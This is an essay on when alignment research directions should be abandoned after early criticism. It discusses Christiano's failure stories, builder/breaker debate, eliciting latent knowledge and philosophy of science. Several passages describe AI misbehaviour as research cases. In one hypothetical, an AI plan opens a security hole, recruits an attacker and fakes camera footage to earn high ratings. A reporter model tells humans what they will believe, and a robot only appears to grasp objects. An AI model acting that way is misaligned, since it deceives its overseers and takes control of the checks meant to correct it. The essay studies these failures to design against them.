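# Stopping alignment research directions early: what a quick objection can save and what a wrong one costs

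## Alignment proposals and how they are criticised before they are built

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that an aligned AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". The word "trying" separates alignment from competence. For example, a route planner that sends a driver down a slow road because its map is out of date has made a mistake. But if it prefers slow roads because its training rewarded minutes spent in the app, it has a goal nobody meant to give it, and a better map will help it find even slower roads.

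Researchers have suggested many ways to keep more powerful systems from ending up with goals like that. They often criticise one another's suggestions before anyone has built anything, and some think the criticism should be blunt. The fail-fast argument is that an objection in the first week can save a researcher months or years on an idea that could never have worked.

### Proposals and research directions

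A proposal is a specific method, such as a training procedure, that somebody claims would help with alignment. A research direction, or agenda, is a central idea and all the proposals for making it work. For example, "use AI systems to help people check other AI systems" is a direction. One proposal within it is to train a model to list the flaws in another model's plans, using plans whose flaws people already know.

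People confuse alignment proposals with research directions, and then they argue past each other. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. He counted this among the bad ideas. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, replied under the post that these ideas were neither crazy nor bad, but that the trouble was that they were "entire research topics unto themselves". Both can be right, because "train an AI to find problems in another AI's plan" has so little detail as a proposal that almost any objection defeats it, while work on it as a research direction has barely started.

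In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain that ARC usually begins with a high-level idea, such as having people label only the data points they feel confident about, which could lead to many different training strategies. The critic first looks for a counterexample that defeats the entire category, and the person defending the idea fills in details only if the critic gets stuck. An objection that defeats one strategy does not rule out the others, so a critic who wants to end a direction needs to find a flaw that no version of it can avoid.

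### Why argument comes before the test

In most engineering, someone who doubts a design can test it by building a small version. Alignment researchers can do this only sometimes, because many of their proposals concern systems that do not exist yet.

Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, explains that developers have a ground truth when a person can read a transcript of a model's behaviour and tell whether something is wrong. They can spot the problem, change the training and look again. When a system is smarter than the people overseeing it, its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. Hubinger judged in November 2025 that current models were still simple enough for people to check directly, so a method meant for smarter systems could not yet be tested on them.

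Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once the systems become superhuman in important areas, and that there might be no clear warning until the danger is close. A researcher who waits for a decisive experiment may therefore get the result too late to use it.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark to find out whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. They say it is needed because work on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, with no ground truth to score it against. Evaluating that work therefore often depends on the judgement of experienced people. They add that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time.

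Some alignment work can already be tested. Public benchmarks measure many alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), as Chen, Wen and Kirchner note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI systems propose training methods against ten such failures, and the strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. Researchers can also build model organisms, which are models deliberately misaligned in a known way, to test whether a technique detects or fixes the problem. Hubinger suspects that the best evidence for future training methods will have to come from these. However, researchers would still have to argue that results from model organisms carry over to systems whose alignment nobody can check.

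Researchers should simply test a proposal for reducing flattery in today's chatbots. Early objections matter most when a proposal promises to help with systems that humans can't check, which are also the systems that worry alignment researchers most.

### Building and breaking

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes a routine for criticising alignment proposals early. He alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a failure story, a concrete and plausible account of how that algorithm leads to a bad outcome. He most wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects any method too inefficient to compete with ordinary, unaligned training.

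His first example starts from a simple design in which an AI watches the world through cameras and controls motors. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict those ratings. Once the AI is running, it searches for plans whose predicted videos would earn high ratings.

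In the failure scenario, the predictive model becomes better than the raters at predicting the world. Some of the available plans gain influence in ways that the model predicts but a person can't see. Christiano imagines a plan that edits some configuration files to open a security hole, then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. With enough influence of this kind, the plan can take over the cameras and make them show false footage. That footage can look much better than any future that could really happen, so people rate it higher and the search selects it. This can happen even if nobody gave the AI a preference for deception, because it only has to search well for videos that people like.

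Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain and possibly a long way off. The story contradicted nothing he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to look for another algorithm. When a commenter asked how compelling a story has to be, he answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible, which he called "a pretty low bar".

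OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) had already described a small, harmless version of this in practice. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues to the scene. They could do so because they could see what the robot was doing, which nobody can in Christiano's story.

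An obvious fix is to ask the model whether the camera footage is accurate. Christiano and colleagues explored this idea with a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Developers train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using only cases where people are sure of the answer. A reporter could get every training answer right either by drawing on the predictive model's knowledge of the vault or by working out what a human watching the video would believe. These two methods give different answers only when the video fools the human, which is the only situation where the reporter is needed.

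Nearly five years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this objection into a theorem. It proves that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. This strongly supports the critics, but a method that is not certain to produce honesty may still produce it, and the theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the model rather than only at its behaviour. Meanwhile, AI companies went on to train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with variants of human feedback. The failure story was a good reason to doubt that human feedback would be enough in the worst case, but not a reason to stop using it.

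ARC's routine for criticising a proposal lets its defender reply to objections. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" proposes a test case in which it might fail. The builder then says what the trained model ought to do in that case, and the breaker describes something bad that the training could produce instead. The builder may challenge this account by demanding more detail, looking for inconsistencies, or arguing that the training would produce the right behaviour after all. If the challenge succeeds, the breaker has to find a new counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends playing this as a cooperative game, since both players want the same thing, and likens it to the ordinary method of philosophy.

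Some failure stories turn out to be impossible when examined closely. Christiano gives an example from his work on imitative generalization, a family of methods that search for models of the world that people can understand. He imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms, with no explicit grasp of the larger things people care about. This was impossible because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail. But when he replaced the atoms with a model that was merely alien to humans, the difficulty came back. His first objection was wrong as stated but pointed to a real problem, which a builder who stopped listening after refuting it would have missed.

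### Why a failure story is quick to find

Christiano expected this way of working to be fast, mainly because it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to work out how the algorithm behaves in practice. Predicting its behaviour requires knowing what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change as developers scale them up. Much of that takes experiments to find out, but a failure story can be written without it. He wants a method that avoids egregious misalignment in every plausible situation, so one plausible situation in which a proposed method fails to do so is enough to refute it. That situation can be a toy case, since a method that works everywhere must work there too.

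Ruling out a doomed algorithm in an afternoon at a whiteboard could save a lot of work. Christiano expected that even with a really good algorithm on paper, making it run in practice would take orders of magnitude more work than the theory.

However, much of this speed comes from Christiano's standard, that a strategy should have no plausible failure story. Somebody who wants a method that will probably work, or one that adds a layer of protection to others, learns much less from a single failure story. They also need to know how likely the failure is, which depends on what neural networks actually learn. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that meets his standard at 25–50%, thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming at all, and argued for doing practical work in parallel with theory.

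### The four outcomes of an early verdict

When a critic objects to a research direction early on, the researchers have to decide whether to continue. Ending the work because of the objection is an early stop. There are four possible outcomes, because the researchers can stop or continue, and the direction either would have worked or would not.

| | Researchers stop | Researchers continue |
|---|---|---|
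| **Direction is unworkable** | They save the time and money the rest of the work would have taken | They spend the time and money, and the direction fails anyway |
| **Direction is workable** | A wrong stop: they lose a method that would have worked | They get a working method, and the critic turns out to be wrong |

The prospect of the top-left outcome understandably tempts people to object bluntly. Johnswentworth's impression, based on what he called very limited data, was that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. He also thought they could move much faster by actively looking for holes in their own plans. If he is even roughly right, a critic who stays polite and vague may delay someone's progress by years.

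Abandoning a workable direction is a much harder mistake to notice than continuing an unworkable one, which leaves a trail of papers, grants and disappointing results. Once researchers abandon a workable direction, nobody runs the experiment that would have proved the critic wrong, and the field comes to assume that the direction does not work. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Radford Neal raised the related worry that the field may need somebody who can see that a standard objection is flawed, and that newcomers who get used to hearing a mentor dismiss their ideas are unlikely to become that person. Another commenter feared that researchers drop ideas for lacking a guarantee of success, when they should drop only those that are guaranteed to fail.

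Critics hear about the bad directions they failed to stop but almost never about the good ones they ended, so a critic could be wrong quite often and still have an excellent reputation. The little direct evidence on first impressions is not encouraging either. Baig and colleagues recruited experienced safety researchers and found that, before discussing the proposals with anyone, the researchers agreed with their peers about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but when two people disagree about which proposal is better, at least one of them is mistaken.

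Whether blunt early objections do more good than harm depends on how often the critics are right and how much is lost when they are wrong.

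## What an early objection can refute

Critics and defenders of an alignment proposal can disagree about what an objection has refuted without noticing it. Suppose a team wants to train one model to report lies in another model's answers. A critic may show that a step in the team's reasoning is wrong, that the procedure they wrote down would fail, that every procedure built on the same idea would fail, or only that the team can't guarantee the procedure will always work. If a step is wrong, the team needs a better argument, and if the procedure would fail, they need a new one. The idea itself is refuted only if every procedure built on it would fail. A procedure that isn't guaranteed to always work may still be useful.

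### Counterexamples to an argument and to its conclusion

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this problem in mathematics. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), he imagines a class discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The pupils guess that V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

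The teacher offers a proof, which starts by imagining that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. The teacher cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on the blackboard. The flat network has lost one face, so the teacher has to show that V − E + F = 1. The teacher draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. The teacher then removes the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

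Suppose a pupil takes a triangle from the middle of the network. Its edges and corners remain because the neighbouring triangles share them, so only a face disappears and the total falls by one. The teacher was wrong about what happens when you remove a triangle. But the cube still satisfies the formula, and the teacher can repair the proof by always removing triangles from the outside inwards. This is a local counterexample, which refutes a step in the proof but not the conclusion.

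A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it is a more serious counterexample. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, whereas Euler's formula requires 2. This is a global counterexample, because the formula is false for this solid whatever proof is offered.

Mathematicians could still keep the formula. They could insist that a hollow cube is not really a polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring, and Downing (2019), in *Method of Monster-Barring*, describes it as strategically redefining the terms so that the counterexample no longer applies. Or they could look for the hidden assumption that the hollow cube violates and, as Currie explains, write it into the theorem as a condition. In this case, the assumption is that the surface will lie flat once one face is removed. The new theorem covers fewer solids, but the condition makes clear which ones.

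Defenders of alignment proposals have the same options. Suppose somebody argues that human feedback is safe because raters always agree with one another. A critic who finds two raters who disagree has refuted the argument, but the average rating may still pick out good plans. Christiano's story about the hacked cameras is a global counterexample, because in it the method itself selects a terrible plan. The hidden assumption is that a future that looks good on video is good. A defender can make this assumption an explicit condition and claim only that human feedback works where raters can tell what a plan does. This narrower claim still covers many things people want from AI systems today. A defender who instead replied that an AI that hacks cameras was never "properly trained" would be barring a monster, which would not make anyone safer.

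### Fatal and fixable flaws

A flaw in a research direction is fatal if no version of the direction can avoid it while keeping the central idea, goal and assumptions, and fixable if some version can avoid it with acceptable drawbacks while keeping the central idea. Whether a flaw is fatal or fixable depends on what the researchers want. For example, being unable to carry lorries is a fatal flaw in a motorway bridge but not a flaw in a footbridge.

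Showing that a flaw is fatal is much harder than showing that it is fixable. One working repair proves a flaw fixable, but a critic who calls it fatal has to rule out versions that nobody has thought of yet. Failure stories against ten versions don't do this, since an eleventh might avoid all ten failures. The critic needs a story that relies only on the central idea. The camera story comes close for the idea of having people judge plans by watching predicted videos. Hiring more raters or showing them longer videos would not help, because the plan gets approved by making the footage look good.

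In a 2022 set of exercises for people applying to work with two alignment researchers, applicants who had picked and criticised a proposal could answer an optional question about how promising it was. A proposal that failed as written still counted as promising if it seemed possibly fixable. Applicants who found it unpromising could name its "most fatal and unfixable issue" and the broadest class of proposals that the issue completely ruled out.

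One person who published an answer ruled out every proposal that came without explicit reasons to expect an aligned AI, which included every specific proposal they knew of. The lack of such reasons is a good ground for not trusting a proposal yet, but it is not a fatal flaw, because somebody may find them later.

### Worst-case and typical-case standards

One polyhedron that breaks a formula refutes the claim that the formula holds for all polyhedra, but not the claim that it holds for most of the solids in a geometry lesson. Similarly, a single failure story matters a great deal to some people who work on alignment and very little to others, depending on whether they are making a claim about every case or about most cases.

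A commenter under *My research methodology* ranked five standards that researchers might hold a method to, from the loosest to the strictest:

1. Naive alignment: they can tell a story about how the method works.
2. Typical-case alignment: they have tried hard to imagine failures, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
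4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: they can also write out an argument that the method won't fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI labs to stop at naive alignment and the better ones to reach typical-case alignment. He or she thought Christiano was working on the worst case. Christiano replied that he saw little difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia, because plausibility comes in degrees. He saw the security mindset as a more distant stopping point, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory before researchers reached it.

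Suppose a lie detector for AI systems misses one lie in twenty. This refutes the claim that it catches every lie. But a company that uses it to choose which answers its staff should check by hand still catches nineteen lies in twenty, so it should keep using the detector.

However, the company needs that figure to hold for the lies its system actually tells. If the system searches for answers that get past the detector, most of its lies will be ones the detector misses. Similarly, in the camera story, plans that fake the footage may be a tiny share of all possible plans, but the AI finds them because they earn the highest ratings. So a critic can use a rare failure against a method that only has to work most of the time, if the critic explains why the system would often run into that failure.

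### The case of imitative generalization

Christiano's work on imitative generalization shows how much can change between a first objection and a considered one. He wanted it to solve a problem with iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge plans. He grouped amplification with debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In his failure story for these methods, an AI finds its model of the world through a search too complex to split into pieces that assistants could handle. The model may then predict events nobody can see, such as what code is running on a computer, and the assistants cannot extract that information.

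With imitative generalization, developers search only among models that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. They score each model on how plausible it looks to a person and on how well the person can use it to predict the data, such as the next pixel of a video. Christiano hoped the highest-scoring model would also let the person tell whether somebody was hacking the camera.

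He then imagined a winning model that describes the world atom by atom and includes an easy way to read the video data off the atoms. A person using it could predict every pixel without knowing which atoms make up a burglar. The developers would like the model to include a dictionary that translates atoms into burglars, but every extra statement makes a model less plausible, and the dictionary does not improve the predictions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the atomic model gets 5,000 points for prediction and loses 1,000 for complexity, which leaves 4,000. The dictionary would subtract another 50 points and add none, lowering the total to 3,950, so the search leaves it out even though people need it.

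Christiano thought this broke the most obvious versions of the method. But the story was impossible because no computer can simulate itself atom by atom, so his objection had not yet refuted anything.

But the argument about the dictionary applies to any model that predicts well in terms people don't share, whether or not those terms are atoms. A real AI would have to reason about parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than ours, or alien. Translating them into human terms would still lower the model's score without ever raising it. Christiano decided that this revised story could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the method.

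I don't think he had refuted the direction at any stage, and he does not seem to have thought so either.

The repaired story refuted the claim that the simple versions of imitative generalization meet Christiano's worst-case standard. But he described imitative generalization as a family of algorithms that differ in how they represent models, search through them and judge their plausibility, and he saw many obvious ways to try to deal with the problem. For example, a new version might score plausibility without any penalty for the dictionary. That might not work, but it would still be imitative generalization. Elsewhere in *My research methodology*, he counts the approach among his reasons for optimism.

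He also found that failure stories get easier to tell as an algorithm becomes more concrete. A direction can therefore survive for a long time just because nobody has written down the details, which makes its survival weak evidence that it will work.

### Repairs that are hard to classify

Some repairs work but cost too much. Christiano rules out methods that can't compete with ordinary training, and notes that it matters a lot whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much. If the only repair makes training 101 times as expensive, the flaw is fatal for a company that has to compete on price, but may be fixable for a government that needs one very reliable system. Critics and defenders should therefore agree on the highest acceptable cost before they argue whether a flaw is fatal. They may also have to wait for experiments, because Christiano expects that researchers will have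 to measure these costs.

Other repairs save the goal by abandoning the central idea. Suppose researchers give up on having people judge videos and learn to read the AI's plans from its internal workings. They may end up with a safe system, but the flaw was still fatal to the direction they started with. It isn't always clear when this has happened. When a commenter asked Christiano why he had moved on from iterated amplification, he answered that there were no "clean lines" between big changes to an algorithm and a new algorithm. Defenders and critics can exploit this by calling a change a new version or a replacement, whichever suits their case. It helps if both sides write down the central idea before they start arguing.

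Even impossibility theorems, which look like the clearest fatal flaws, depend on assumptions, so a critic who relies on one must also argue that its assumptions hold closely enough in practice. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about honesty, for example, is fatal only to attempts to get certainty from feedback on behaviour alone. Minsky and Papert's results on perceptrons, an early type of neural network, likewise did not rule out networks with more layers.

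A good impossibility result can also help researchers looking for a solution. Christiano calls an explanation of why alignment might be impossible a second "victory condition" for his work, partly because it could show which extra assumptions any working method would need.

### Unlikely to work but worth pursuing

A critic who doesn't show that a flaw is fatal may still convince everybody that the direction will probably fail. Whether researchers should then stop is a separate question. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it, which means spending time testing and developing it. *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup, 2017) describes how many nineteenth-century chemists worked on Dalton's atomic theory without accepting it. Berzelius did extensive work on atomic weights while pointing out the theory's many problems.

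Physicists have even had good reasons to keep testing a theory they had already rejected. In the late 1980s they tested a proposed "fifth force" with about 1% of the strength of gravity and a range of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded it as conclusively refuted, but some kept running the experiments because the equipment was already in place and they could use it to improve their techniques and test other possible corrections to gravity.

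Nyrup treats the choice of what to pursue as a decision under uncertainty. In his simplest model, researchers who have not made up their minds about a hypothesis may end up accepting it, rejecting it or staying undecided. They gain if they accept a truth or reject a falsehood, and lose if they do the opposite. Applied to the claim that some version of a direction works, the expected gain is:

P(works) × [A·a − B·b] + P(fails) × [C·c − D·d]

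If the direction works, we find this out with probability a, gaining A, and wrongly reject it with probability b, losing B. If it fails, we find this out with probability c, gaining C, and wrongly trust it with probability d, losing D.

Suppose, for illustration, that A = 100, B = 20, C = 5 and D = 40, and that a = 0.6, b = 0.1, c = 0.7 and d = 0.05. If the direction has a 10% chance of working, the expected gain is 0.1 × 58 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 7.15. If a critic's strong objection lowers that chance to 2%, the expected gain falls to 2.63. The objection is then a good reason to stop if the work uses resources worth 5 points. If it uses resources worth only 1 point, the work is still worth doing, even though everybody expects it to fail.

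The researchers also need to ask what else they could do with the time. Nyrup leaves costs out of his simplest model because it isn't clear that money and knowledge can be measured on the same scale. He suggests that researchers could instead fix a budget and choose the set of projects with the highest expected value. He doesn't claim that scientists actually calculate like this, but the model shows why "this probably won't work" isn't enough to decide whether a project is worth pursuing. The critic should also say how much the work would cost, what people would learn if it failed and which better project the researchers are neglecting.

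Critics can't investigate everything. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that he received about fifty preprints a week and could not give all the ideas he was sent a fair hearing. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested taking up a hypothesis early if it is quick to test, and thought its improbability could sometimes count in its favour. A critic who suspects an idea is bad may therefore do best to test it, if the test would take only an afternoon.

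### How long to protect a young direction

New research directions are at a disadvantage because nobody has had time to answer the objections to them. Lakatos thought scientists should allow for this, and he wanted young research programmes to be "sheltered for a while from a powerful established rival". In his account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters don't revise, and guidance on how to change everything else when they run into trouble.

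When Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913, it violated the accepted laws of electrodynamics. He did not claim that it was correct, but he hoped that its general point of view would lead to knowledge of how atoms are built. Physicists revised it repeatedly to deal with new anomalies, and modern quantum mechanics eventually replaced it. A critic who called the model false in 1913 would have been right, but physicists would have lost a great deal if they had stopped working on it for that reason.

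But almost anybody with a failing idea can compare it to Bohr's. Lakatos's own test was whether changes to a programme led to new predictions, at least some of which came true. He called a programme degenerating when its supporters only explained away its failures. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend replied that any decline might be the start of a much longer advance, so scientists never have to give up. Lakatos at least sometimes conceded this, and wrote that a scientist could rationally stick with a degenerating programme while admitting its poor record.

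Letting researchers continue any direction as long as they admit the risk is too lenient, because they could then continue a failing one forever. The philosopher Alan Musgrave compared choosing a direction to choosing between two roads around a mountain. An avalanche could block either road in the next five minutes, but a traveller should still take the one that is usually clear. Philip Quinn imagined a poor shot choosing between hunting rabbits and hunting tigers, when a wounded tiger may kill her. Hunting tigers would be a bad choice even if she admitted the danger.

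Lakatos also suggested that journals could refuse papers from degenerating programmes and funders could refuse them money, while scientists stayed free to work on whatever they liked. Nyrup objects that if editors and funders have good reasons to withhold support, the scientists have the same reasons to stop. He prefers to separate whether somebody should pursue an idea from whether a particular person should. A critic can, without contradiction, advise a newcomer against a direction and hope that two experienced researchers will keep working on it.

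## The fail-fast argument, premise by premise

The case for blunt early objections rests on five claims:

1. Most new research directions are unworkable.
2. A critic can often see this early.
3. The proposer will understand the objection and act on it.
4. The proposer has something better to do with the freed time.
5. Wrong stops are rare, cheap or reversible.

These claims don't have to hold every time, but their weaknesses compound. If critics recognise half of the unworkable directions and half of the proposers listen, three quarters of the unworkable directions still go ahead. If wrongly stopping a good direction does enough damage, even a critic who is almost always right can do more harm than good.

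### Finding out early that a project will fail

Jacob Steinhardt made a general case for failing fast in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), an essay he wrote as a graduate student at Stanford. MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, recommends the essay to newcomers, and *Tips for empirical alignment research* repeats its main rule, to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate".

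Steinhardt used to start his projects with the easy parts, then discover that the hard part couldn't be done and have to throw the rest away. He made little progress for over a year. After he changed the order of his work, he completed a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped.

His new rule was to start with whatever is likely to reveal a failure fastest. Suppose a project has two tasks and fails if either task fails. One takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success. The other takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If a researcher does the short task first and it fails, she saves the 240 minutes she would have spent on the long one. This happens 10% of the time, so she saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average. If she does the long task first, it has a 60% chance of failing and saving her the 30-minute task, which is 18 minutes on average. So she should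 start with the short task.

This assumes that she learns whether a task has failed only when she gets to the end of it. Steinhardt's other method assumes that a failure is as likely to turn up in one minute of work as in the next. If failures turn up at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of working for t hours without meeting one is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to p, the task's chance of success, gives:

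λ = −ln(p) / t

Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time*, whose author has since disowned its career advice, calculates the rates as −ln(0.9) / 0.5 = 0.21 failures per hour for the short task and −ln(0.4) / 4 = 0.23 for the long one. The researcher should start with the task that has the higher rate, which is now the long one.

The order reverses because a failed long task no longer takes the full 4 hours. She will often hit the problem partway through and stop, so starting with the long task is less risky. The order barely matters in this example, though, since the project takes a little under 170 minutes on average either way. It would take 246 minutes if she only noticed failures at the end of each task, so noticing them sooner saves her more than an hour. A good objection could reveal the failure before she starts.

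Steinhardt also recommends low-effort checks on whether each part of a project is feasible. If one component of a system is hard to build, a researcher can use a fake version, for instance one that looks up the right answers, and see how well the rest of the system performs. If the system performs badly even with a perfect component, the researcher doesn't need to build the real one.

He learned this after spending months trying different approaches to a problem before he realised that they were all failing for the same reason. He had had enough data to see this after a couple of weeks. If an approach has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 versions to try. A failed experiment rules out one of them, but an explanation of the failure may rule out all 1,000.

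But Steinhardt sets a high standard for ruling something out. "This doesn't seem like it will work" does not meet it, and neither does losing enthusiasm after a few failures. He treats pessimism as a good reason to try to show that an approach can't work. When he fails to show this, he often becomes more optimistic about it. So his essay is a good argument for looking for fatal flaws early, but not for stopping a direction on a hunch.

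### Most new directions are unworkable

Alignment researchers with very different tastes agree that most ideas fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's research at Google DeepMind, Nanda (2025) said that most things a researcher could be doing are not fruitful, so people need something that helps them fail fast. Shimi (2022) wrote in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal.

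Nobody knows what share of alignment directions fail, because researchers rarely write about the ones they gave up. Any claim that 95% of directions are unworkable is therefore a guess. Economists who study innovation have the same problem, since they mostly work from patents and published papers, which leave out the ideas people dropped.

Even if the guess is right, it may not be a reason to stop. Shimi wants more work on proposals he doubts will succeed, because he thinks science advances through mistakes that capture part of the answer. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the universe, his system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Shimi disagreed with how ARC had set up the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and with every solution on offer, but he thought the problem had prompted a lot of productive discussion. A failed direction can leave behind tools,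 results or understanding that people go on using. If these are worth as much as the effort spent on the direction, stopping it early saves nothing.

Shimi is right that an unworkable direction can be valuable, but he chose his historical examples knowing how they turned out. For every Copernicus there may be hundreds of astronomers whose wrong ideas led nowhere, and he admits that most of the mistakes he wants people to make will be "garbage". He also expects to criticise many current approaches, and expects researchers to redirect or abandon them. So he and a fail-fast critic could agree that a direction is unworkable and disagree only about how much anyone would learn from it. The critic should therefore ask what the proposer expects to have left if the central idea fails, and give much more weight to a dataset that other people can use than to "experience".

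### A critic can often see this early

Christiano expected objections to come quickly because a critic needs only one failure story, whereas a proposer has to work out how the method would behave. An outside critic has another advantage. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's link to *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* observed that even smart people avoid the part of a project that would show them they are doing the wrong thing, often without realising it. A colleague who has spent no time on the project has no reason to avoid that part.

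But the colleague also knows less about it. *My research process* notes that mentors usually have good general instincts about research, but that the researcher knows far more about the specific problem and can therefore sometimes make better decisions than even a very senior person.

*My supervillain origin story* describes how easily a critic can miss something. A group of readers found what looked like a counterexample to a paper and were halfway through an email telling the authors that it was wrong. When they checked the paper once more, they found the same counterexample discussed near the end, with an explanation that an early assumption excluded it. The paper was correct, and one of the readers became an enthusiast for its ideas.

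These readers had a finished paper to check. Someone who objects to a new direction in its first week usually has only a paragraph or a conversation to go on, and the proposer may not have stated the assumption that would answer the objection. The critic can fill some of these gaps by asking before judging, but often the proposer doesn't know the answer yet either.

Another worry is that argument is the wrong way to judge research ideas. A commenter on *Tips for empirical alignment research* thought abstract ideas in deep learning were hard, perhaps impossible, to refute, and preferred to try many approaches quickly. Another commenter pointed out that anyone with an AI agent can now run a batch of experiments on an idea soon after discussing it.

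*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* answers this well by arguing that the dangerous situations are mostly the ones where people can't spot problems and correct them as they go. A method meant for those situations can pass every test available today and still fail.

I put less weight on this reply than critics usually do. It explains why critics have to rely on argument, but it doesn't show that they argue well. The same lack of tests that keeps a proposer from learning that a method fails also keeps a critic from learning that an objection was wrong, so critics are likely to be most accurate about proposals that could have been tested anyway.

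### The proposer will understand the objection and act on it

An objection saves no time if the proposer ignores it. Some proposers are eager for criticism but can't get any. One forum user offered $1,000 on their profile to anyone who changed their view. Nobody took up the offer, though one person replied that they hadn't known about it, and the user decided it was more efficient to look for flaws in their own ideas. They found it especially hard to get critics to describe a failure in detail, and vague remarks didn't always persuade them.

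There is much more evidence about how students respond to feedback. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants and found that feedback improved outcomes by about half a standard deviation on average, a medium-sized effect. But an earlier review of 131 studies found that about a third of the effects were negative, meaning that people did worse with feedback.

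Feedback also did more for students' knowledge and physical skills than for their motivation and behaviour. This matters for the fail-fast argument because giving up a direction is a change in behaviour. A proposer can understand an objection and still carry on, perhaps because a grant depends on the project or because they hope to find a way round the problem.

These studies are about pupils and students, who usually get feedback from somebody who knows the right answer. An alignment researcher can reasonably doubt that the critic knows it. So some proposers are right to refuse to stop, and a critic can't measure success by how many people gave in. Ideally, proposers would give in more often when the objection is right, but they can only do that if they can tell whether it is right.

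### The proposer has something better to do

*My research process* warns that people can spend weeks or months on a failed direction, and suggests asking how to find out as fast as possible that a direction is doomed. But a researcher who drops a doomed direction has to work on something else, which will probably fail too. If 95% of new directions are unworkable, then on average 95% of the replacements are too.

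Switching directions also has drawbacks. People who do it constantly never explore anything properly, and *My research process* warns that they will learn nothing. It also suggests that the value of almost anything a beginner does comes from what they learn. Someone who spends three months on a doomed project may learn to run experiments, read papers critically and recognise other doomed projects.

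The fail-fast critic can accept all this. A replacement with a 5% chance of working is still better than a direction with no chance, and a beginner can learn to run experiments on a project that might work. Researchers can also often try a direction briefly before deciding whether to spend months on it. Nanda's team lets people follow their curiosity in a promising area, but aims to check after two weeks whether they have found anything true and useful. If they haven't, they try another approach to the same problem or move on to a different one.

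Nanda had reason to want such checks. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. For the first half of the year, the team tried to improve the technique's scores on mediocre measures, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much. Then they asked what it could be used for. They found it was good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than much simpler methods at detecting a concept researchers already had in mind. An objection at the start of 2024 might have saved the team several months. But if a critic had persuaded them to drop the technique altogether, they would have missed its use for suggesting new explanations.

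### Wrong stops are rare, cheap or reversible

A critic needs only one of these to be true. Frequent wrong stops do little harm if researchers soon discover the mistake and start again, and permanent ones may be tolerable if they almost never happen.

In *Butterfly Ideas*, Elizabeth says she enjoys intellectual combat with her friends, but finds that some of them crush an idea before it can develop, which feels awful and can end promising lines of investigation. A defender of fail-fast criticism may answer that a good idea will survive because somebody else will think of it or its author will return to it. This is sometimes true, but the second person to have the idea may get the same objection from the same critic, and colleagues who heard about the first verdict may repeat it without checking.

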